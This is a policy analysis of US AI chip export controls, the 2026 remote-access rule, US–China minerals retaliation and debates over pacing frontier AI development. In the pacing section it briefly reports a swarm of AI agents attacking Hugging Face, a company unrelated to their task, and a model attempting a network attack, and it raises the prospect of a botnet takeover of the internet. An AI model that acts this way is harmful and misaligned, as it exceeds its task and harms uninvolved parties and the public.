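The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarises. They restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore kept its chips' processing power, slowed their connections and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on H800s. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* closed this gap by dropping the test for connection speed, and Nvidia responded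 by designing the H20.

The Biden administration's last large step was the diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), companies from the United States and 18 allied countries would have had the easiest terms for building data centres abroad. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also included a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

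After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, which also ended the control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). American policy has therefore returned to controlling hardware.

The Trump administration has also changed its mind about chip exports to China. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, which stopped sales. By August it was willing to grant them if Nvidia handed over 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the computing power of the H20. The following month BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of that class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It limits shipments of a product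 to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

A cap of this kind limits China's purchases to a share of American purchases but sets no fixed number. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. But American customers were moving to newer chips, so the cap tightens as they buy fewer H200s.

### The rule on remote access

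Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's earlier support for a bill to give it power over remote access suggests that it doubted it already had that power. A company that wants to challenge the new rule could therefore argue that BIS lacks authority over remote access.

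With BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November, the agency gets round the problem by regulating the chips. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries abroad count as Chinese if the ultimate parent is. If the data centre takes on a large Chinese customer later, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, which needs a licence of its own. (The rule speaks of "Super Intelligence" chips, but only because an executive order has renamed AI; it covers ordinary AI hardware.)

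The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 750 H100s, an older Nvidia chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H200, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The time a training run takes is

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times r \times u}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in the run, $N$ the number of chips, $r$ the speed of each and $u$ the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. With 750 chips, $10^{15}$ operations a second each and $u = 0.4$, the developer gets $3\times10^{17}$ operations a second. A run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, about $10^{25}$ operations, would take just over a year. A run the size of Grok 4's, at fifty times as many, would take more than fifty years. Calculating with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both. So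 the threshold leaves room for experiments and small models, and rules out training at the frontier without a licence.

A Chinese company could try to rent 700 chips in each of ten data centres. This would help little with training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and BIS counts sites that share work as linked. It might work better for serving users, whose requests can go to separate sites, though BIS also counts sites as linked if a network balances the load between them.

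BIS will review applications under the new rule case by case, while a presumption of denial still applies to direct sales of the best chips. In principle, a Chinese company could get permission to rent chips that it would probably not be allowed to buy. How much the rule restricts China's access depends on licensing decisions that BIS has yet to make.

Several other provisions affect how well the rule will work:

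- Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Holland & Knight adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need one too, with an exception for approved companies.
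- Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. Anything that generates text, images or software is not.
- Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Companies that re-export or pass on covered chips also lose the usual exemption for small amounts of American content if they know of a forbidden use. A server built abroad that contains covered chips stays under the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

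### Smuggling, renting and copying

The clearest recent case of suspected smuggling involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. The company's rental business was separate from the alleged diversion, but an inspector can't tell from a shipment's paperwork alone which of the two the chips are for.

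Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* repeats allegations that $7.5 billion of chips were diverted and, from unnamed sources, that 1.5 million were smuggled. If both figures describe the same chips, each chip cost $5,000 on average. Nvidia's AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so at least one figure is probably wrong.

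Chinese companies may also have bought chips openly through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a sale to any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence, wherever that company is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that enforcement may have lapsed for 18 months before that, but Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. Law firms' accounts of the older rules, such as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), say that those rules covered Chinese-owned companies worldwide. If so, the weakness was in how the rules were enforced.

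Chip controls do not directly restrict distillation, since a developer can query an American model from any computer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, the total is about 16 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. That would be too little to train a large model from scratch but plenty for post-training, where worked examples of difficult tasks are expensive to produce.

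Distillation replaces research and data more than chips, because the copying developer still needs hardware for its base model and its customers. The usual remedies, such as blocking accounts and refusing service to Chinese-owned companies, depend on American developers identifying their users. The accusations American agencies made in September 2026 added political support for these measures, but a model's answers rarely prove where it learned them.

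### Chinese chips and thriftier models

Some Chinese companies can replace Nvidia's chip designs but still rely on South Korea's Samsung for manufacturing. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, have both looked for alternatives to scarce Nvidia processors, and both are Samsung customers, according to Asianet Newsable. The November rule threatens that arrangement, although the Financial Times did not establish that Samsung had stopped shipments to either company. Huawei has had to rely far more on SMIC, whose capacity is limited.

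Better methods have eased the chip shortage faster than new factories could. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This cuts the arithmetic per token to about an eighteenth of what using all of them would require. DeepSeek also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of the same chip. But it published both methods, and American companies can apply them to far more chips. Efficient methods help a follower reach a given level, but once they are public they do little to reduce the leader's advantage.

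### Minerals

China's strongest answer is a set of controls of its own. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials. The two governments' measures have often come in pairs:

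| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US |
| April 2025 | Announces global tariffs; requires licences for the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Extends restrictions to affiliates of listed companies | Widens its rare-earth controls |
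| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the minerals ban and the wider rare-earth controls for a year |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Extends the rare-earth pause to 10 January 2027; after the American rule, threatens countermeasures, then extends the minerals suspension to 27 January |

In October 2025 China copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. It claimed the right to license foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as BIS licenses Taiwanese chips made with American machines. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025. BIS (2025) suspended the affiliates rule that November.

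On 24 November 2026, three days before the suspension of the minerals ban was due to end, China's Commerce Ministry extended it to 27 January 2027. Washington had just published the remote-access rule, which the ministry had called a departure from the leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The extension lasts two months, compared with a year for the first suspension. The tariff truce and the pause on the wider rare-earth controls end slightly earlier, on 10 January.

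The extension left many of China's export controls in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had suspended only the restrictions aimed specifically at the United States. General licensing requirements remain. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on exports to American military users also remains. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and Beijing again reserved the right to respond.

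Beijing has to make its next decision on minerals before the American February deadline for data centres, so it will probably have to choose before it knows how many Chinese companies will keep their rented chips.

### Do the controls preserve a useful lead?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, says in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new rule will "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The best evidence for his view comes from the Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Baidu and ByteDance would have little reason to look for substitutes if they could get all the Nvidia chips they wanted. The large difference in the size of training runs also supports his view.

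Critics reply that the results show no such difference. Four years after the first controls, Chinese models are still only months behind, with no steady trend in the lag. If denying chips were decisive, the lag should have grown as the rules tightened.

Supporters can answer that the rules tightened mostly on paper. In those years Chinese developers had the H800, then the H20, along with rented and smuggled chips, and chips stay useful for several years after they are bought. This is fair, but it makes the supporters' claim hard to test, because they can blame any Chinese success on gaps in the controls. The remote-access rule could provide a better test. If BIS enforces it and refuses most licences, Chinese developers should fall further behind in 2027, especially on models that need very large training runs. If they keep pace anyway, the case for the controls would be much weaker.

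The evidence so far indicates that the controls make Chinese training runs smaller and leave Chinese companies with less capacity to serve customers. The controls probably also add to China's lag behind the United States, but nobody has shown by how many months. A longer American lead does not by itself make anyone safer, since American companies can use the extra months to build faster.

### Do they speed up self-sufficiency and spoil talks?

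Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years and that the controls had spurred Chinese competitors. Huang wants to sell chips in China, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. A company such as Huawei needs customers who will accept inferior chips while it improves them, and an American ban gives it those customers.

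China evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not Americans are willing to sell. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. When Washington let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip to China in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip.

Banning chip exports to China raises demand for Chinese chips, but banning exports of chipmaking tools limits how many China can make. Huang's argument is therefore strong against a ban on chips alone but much weaker against both bans together, at least until Chinese toolmakers catch up. China's minerals ban carries a similar risk for China, because it encourages other countries to develop new suppliers, which American officials are already urging them to do.

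Events in November 2026 give the claim about talks some support. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of breaking an understanding between the two presidents, and a government that believes this has less reason to trust American promises about AI safety. Yet three days after Washington released the rule, Xi met Trump and called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and within a week China had extended the minerals suspension. The rule had barely taken effect by then, though, and China had other reasons to keep the truce, including tariff relief, so it may become less cooperative once data centres start turning Chinese customers away.

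The wish for good relations with China has also weakened the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ETV Bharat reported. The Treasury and the National Security Council ended up writing the remote-access rule, according to BIS (2026). A week after its release, Trump helped Huang regain his post at Nvidia, which he had left over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

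This wavering hurts both purposes. Beijing has little reason to offer anything on safety if it expects Washington to relax a control for the sake of a summit, or to impose a new one whatever Beijing does. The controls would be more useful in a negotiation if the United States said which ones it would lift and in exchange for what, but it has mostly traded them for concessions on tariffs and minerals.

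## How rivalry shapes AI rules and company safety decisions

Washington uses export controls to slow China's AI development. The same rivalry gives American politicians and companies a reason not to restrain their own work, since doing so might let China win. This argument has shaped American policy since 2025, and one leading company has included a version of it in its safety policy. It has had less effect on individual model releases, some of which American officials delayed in 2026 because the models looked dangerous.

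### The American plan to win

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". It opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", yet it has only three substantive references to China, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. The rivalry is more the plan's premise than its subject, and the administration concluded from it, among other things, that the government should cut regulation. The plan also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules.

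The Biden administration also competed with China, but Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that Biden's officials saw AI as a race that the country could lead but not necessarily win, while Trump's officials think it can and should be won. A government that expects the race to continue indefinitely has reason to manage the risks it creates along the way, because it will have to live with them, whereas one that expects the first to finish to win permanently is likely to see almost any precaution as lost time.

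The administration kept the parts of safety policy that it could justify on national security grounds. Werbach notes that it narrowed the government's work to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), where failure could be catastrophic, and gave less weight to bias, privacy and misinformation.

### The fight over state laws

With no general federal law on AI, several states wrote their own. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers disclose their security protocols. The administration and its allies in Congress wanted a federal law that would pre-empt, or override, the states' laws.

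In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the country would lose the AI race to China, but the Senate blocked it in July. *Trump urges US Congress to block state AI rules* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that opponents feared the ban would hinder protections for children and copyright. These concerns, which had little to do with frontier AI, outweighed the argument about China.

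Trump tried again in November 2025, calling for a single federal standard. "If we don't, then China will easily catch us," he wrote. On the same day he said the United States was "leading by a lot". Both statements can be true only if state laws would greatly delay American developers, and he gave no estimate of the delay. In December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

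Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would cost perhaps 1% to 2%, against a tenfold American advantage in computing power. A 2% loss would reduce that advantage to 9.8-fold. The estimate seems about right for disclosure or testing rules that a company can follow while it keeps working, but it doesn't cover rules that impose a delay. A law that made developers hold each finished model for three months would use up more than a third of an eight-month lead, however cheap the tests were. The argument that safety rules would make America lose to China is therefore weak against most of the laws that states have passed, but much stronger against a mandatory slowdown.

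### A pledge to pause, with a condition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

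The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the new condition gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut testing short.

The competitor can also be American. Anthropic's nearest rivals are US companies such as OpenAI, while the best Chinese models have mostly been four to nine months behind. If OpenAI adopted the same condition and the two companies were a few weeks apart, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would pause, even if China had no AI at all. An American law binding both companies could solve that problem without Beijing's agreement, at least for a pause shorter than the lead over China.

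In a paper about China that presents two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the norms. It says that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number later rose to 1,224.

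In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace, or deliberately slow, progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague.

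Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind. The letter suggests that the labs might be in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If the signatories would really prefer a general slowdown to winning alone, a reliable way to check on one another might be enough to bring one about. But signing a letter is easy, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if it had a chance to get ahead.

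### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, without halting training. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

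His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need the government's help, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
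3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The step that Anthropic took by itself costs it little time. Both steps that would actually slow it down depend on other people.

Amodei also attached a condition about foreign rivals. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and called for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on smuggling and measures against unauthorised distillation. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) adds that he thinks the American lead limits how far democracies can slow AI development by themselves. Keeping the largest possible lead conflicts with slowing down for safety, because slowing down reduces the lead. The two aims are compatible only if the controls lengthen the lead and companies spend the extra months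 on safety work.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, responded favourably. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary. He said Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example is some evidence that a company can slow down alone. But it doesn't show that companies can individually control the pace of frontier development, because a company can delay one product and still train the next at full speed.

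Other critics questioned whether Amodei should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. That does not make Amodei's warnings wrong, but it is a good reason for governments to set the terms of any slowdown.

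In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. To demonstrate it, Amodei would have to say which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

### How much delay the lead would pay for

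Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. The American lead of about eight months looks too short for that, though this depends on how fast China would advance if American companies slowed down.

Measure progress in months of work at today's American pace. Let $L$ be the American lead, $s$ the new American speed as a share of today's, and $c$ the Chinese speed on the same scale. If $c$ is greater than $s$, China draws level after $L/(c-s)$ months. By then the Americans have delayed their own progress by

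$$D = \frac{L(1-s)}{c-s}$$

If the lead is eight months and American companies go at half speed, the results are:

| Chinese speed, $c$ | Months until China draws level | Total American delay, $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect on China) | 16 | 8 months |
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 months |
| 0.75 | 32 | 16 months |
| 0.6 | 80 | 40 months |

If China does not slow down, the United States can delay by exactly the length of its lead, whatever speed it chooses. To gain a year, slowing the American frontier would have to slow China to about 83% of today's pace.

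A slower America would probably slow China somewhat. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* also expects China to slow if America does. But nobody has measured $c$, which would change over time as Chinese laboratories learned to do more of their own research. All these figures also let the lead fall to zero, which Amodei would not accept.

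On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that the size of the risks depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei intends the principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. He still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

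Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China raced regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. The two men disagree mainly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. The United States might manage a year of extra safety work with its own lead and some slowing in China, but ten years would require China's agreement.

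### Trump's answer and the White House Accord

Two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He posted on 21 September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Then, at the United Nations, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

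On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

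The accord fits the race argument well because it adds checks without limiting how fast anyone builds. Since most of the leading American developers signed it, a company that complies should not fall far behind the others. But the signatories know that none of them faces a legal penalty for skimping on controls.

Trump's position on domestic rules is less clear than his rejection of global ones. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* transcribes the same word as "robust". Trump could oppose globalist regulation and still accept a strict American law, but opposing robust regulation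 would rule one out. The word "globalist" fits his United Nations speech better.

His administration has also been more willing to hold back individual models than this language suggests. Fortune reported that by late July 2026 Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Washington accepted these delays, possibly because the abilities that made the models valuable in a race also made them dangerous in the wrong hands.

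### China's rules

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. Developers must register their models with the authorities and have them tested, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. American opponents of regulation sometimes wrongly suggest that China has no restrictions comparable to those they oppose.

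The early rules were there to protect China's control of online information. Regulators have since used the same tools for other purposes:

- Labelling. Since September 2025 services have had to mark AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.
- Human-like services. Strict rules on companion chatbots and similar products took effect on 15 July 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable custom humanlike agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).
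- Agents. Safeguards for AI that acts on its own are beginning to appear.

Sheehan judges that China regulated AI without dramatically slowing innovation. The lag figures are consistent with that, since Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones as the rules accumulated. But the figures don't show how fast China would have moved without the rules, and the chip shortage makes this even harder to judge. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a more careful version of the complaint, saying that China's regulation was more streamlined than America's. That supports having one good American standard rather than none.

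Chinese developers face more rules than American ones, but not the kind that would matter most if advanced AI escaped human control. Most of China's rules cover what a service shows to the public, and the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that companies only develop or use internally. None of the measures above makes a laboratory slow its training or keep a dangerous model's weights private. Moonshot could plan to publish Kimi K3's weights even though the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting a network attack. Sheehan also notes that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States.

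Beijing has given no sign that it would slow down at Washington's request. A foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook", KPBS reported. Both mainly attacked the plan to hold China back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

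Chinese officials do worry about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and that some countries, which he did not name, could now find software vulnerabilities on a large scale. But fear of American AI gives a minister reason to want faster Chinese progress as well as limits. Xi called for coordination on AI in November, but the Chinese account of his meeting with Trump described no specific safety mechanism that the two had agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

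### Is China racing to AGI?

The argument "If we slow down, China wins" usually assumes that China has the same goal. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. Werbach writes that AGI is less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers, and that China treats AI as a means to other ends. The main Chinese policy of the period, the "AI+" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025, supports his view. It focuses on using AI in industry, science, public services and daily life. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI.

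Chinese companies' habit of publishing model weights also suggests that China's government does not expect AGI to bring a decisive advantage. If it did, it would probably not encourage its best companies to release models that the United States can use.

Most of the evidence on the other side comes from the companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence. These statements are hard to reconcile with Werbach's description of Chinese developers. Sheehan, who knows China's AI policy well, describes an accelerating race between the two countries to build the most powerful systems first. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told NDTV that both countries see AI as one of the most important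 arenas of competition, if not the most important.

Distinguishing Chinese companies from the Chinese state resolves much of this conflict. Several companies want AGI, while the state wants widespread AI, its own chips and no dependence on America. There is little public evidence of a state programme to reach superintelligence first. A chip shortage could hide such an ambition, because a country that lacks the chips for the largest training runs looks much like one that doesn't want them. Clearer evidence would be Beijing pooling the country's scarce chips in one laboratory or telling companies to stop publishing their models' weights.

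Even if China isn't racing to build AGI, the United States might not be able to slow down safely. A follower that copies well will reach today's American capabilities in about eight months whether or not AGI is its goal. But a sudden Chinese sprint past the frontier would be less likely, which would weaken the case for treating every lost month as an emergency.

Talk of a race may also help to create one. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay on relations between the United States and China, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao argues that such talk makes speed the priority, discourages both sides from sharing information and leads each to read the other's precautions as strategic moves. The reception of Amodei's essay is a fair example, although he invited it by combining measures against China with a plea for safety.

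### Does deregulation buy security?

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules for the sake of a lead makes sense on security grounds only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down substantially, and racing without safeguards makes the country safer on balance. He thinks all three assumptions fail.

On durability, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Score gaps can overstate convergence, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because with a steady lag of eight months China still gets each American capability within a year.

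Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, which a review found generally has small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a carmaker can withstand a year's delay far more easily than an AI developer with an eight-month lead.

His argument about the balance of security is better. He expects a lack of oversight to lead to more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that its developers cannot control. Many of these harms would fall on Americans whichever country led in AI. For example, an American model could help a terrorist make a pathogen even if Chinese models were less capable.

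A defender of the race can answer that even a short lead can be decisive. If AI is now speeding up AI research, as Amodei believes, an eight-month lead could become an enormous gap in capability, and the leader might be able to act before the follower caught up. Abiri's evidence also creates a difficulty for him. If capabilities spread within months, the United States has given up part of its lead for a rule that only briefly delays when a terrorist can download a Chinese model with the same capabilities.

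This is a serious reply, and it shows that American rules would not be enough by themselves. But a rapid burst of self-improvement is also when developers are most likely to lose control of a system, so it is a bad time to be without safeguards. The point about diffusion also applies much more to rules on models than to other safety rules. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of the measures Abiri defends, works the same way whether the customer got help from an American or a Chinese model, and it takes up no AI developer's time.

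## Whether a dominant power makes restraint easier

Trump's AI plan and Amodei's first essay on pacing differ on how fast companies should build, but both call for the United States to stay well ahead of China. Amodei expects a large lead to make caution easier. Economists and political scientists argued over a similar idea in the 1970s and 1980s, when many believed the United States was losing its dominance of the world economy. They were writing about trade and money, so only some of their reasoning applies to AI. A few weapons and environmental agreements offer more direct tests of the idea.

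### Hegemonic stability theory

The economist Charles Kindleberger started the debate in 1973 with a history of the Great Depression. He insisted that the world economy had to have "one stabilizer", a role he thought Britain had filled in the late nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. He argued that the slump of 1929 was unusually deep and long because Britain was no longer able to fill that role and the United States was not yet willing. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) lists three services that Kindleberger expected of a leading state: buying other countries' exports, lending to them in bad times and supplying cash in a crisis.

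His argument became known as hegemonic stability theory, a hegemon being a state with overwhelming power. It has four premises:

- Order is a public good. States that pay nothing still benefit, and one state's benefit takes nothing from the others, so each would rather leave the bill to somebody else.
- A dominant state gets such a large share of the benefit that it comes out ahead even if it pays for everything.
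- It can make other states follow the rules or share the cost, for example by threatening to cut off trade.
- No group of states would manage the same thing together.

If all four hold, order should last while one state dominates and decay when that state declines.

Kindleberger stressed the leader's willingness to bear burdens for others. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner stressed its self-interest, and allowed that a hegemon might enforce rules that helped it and hurt other countries. With AI, a benevolent hegemon would slow its own companies to make everyone safer, while a coercive one would stop other countries from building it but continue its own development. Export controls are closer to coercion, since they restrict China and leave American developers free.

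The premise about paying is easy to put in numbers. Suppose some piece of international order is worth $B$ to all states together and costs $C$, and state $i$ receives a share $s_i$ of the benefit. It will pay the whole cost alone if

$$s_iB > C$$

Suppose the total benefit is 100 and the cost is 30. A state that receives 40% of the benefit gains 10 even if it pays the full cost. If the largest state receives only 25%, it would lose 5.

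A dominant state could supply some AI safety by paying for research on controlling AI systems and giving the results to everyone, including rivals. Even giving research away can be difficult. A study of American nuclear-safety cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.

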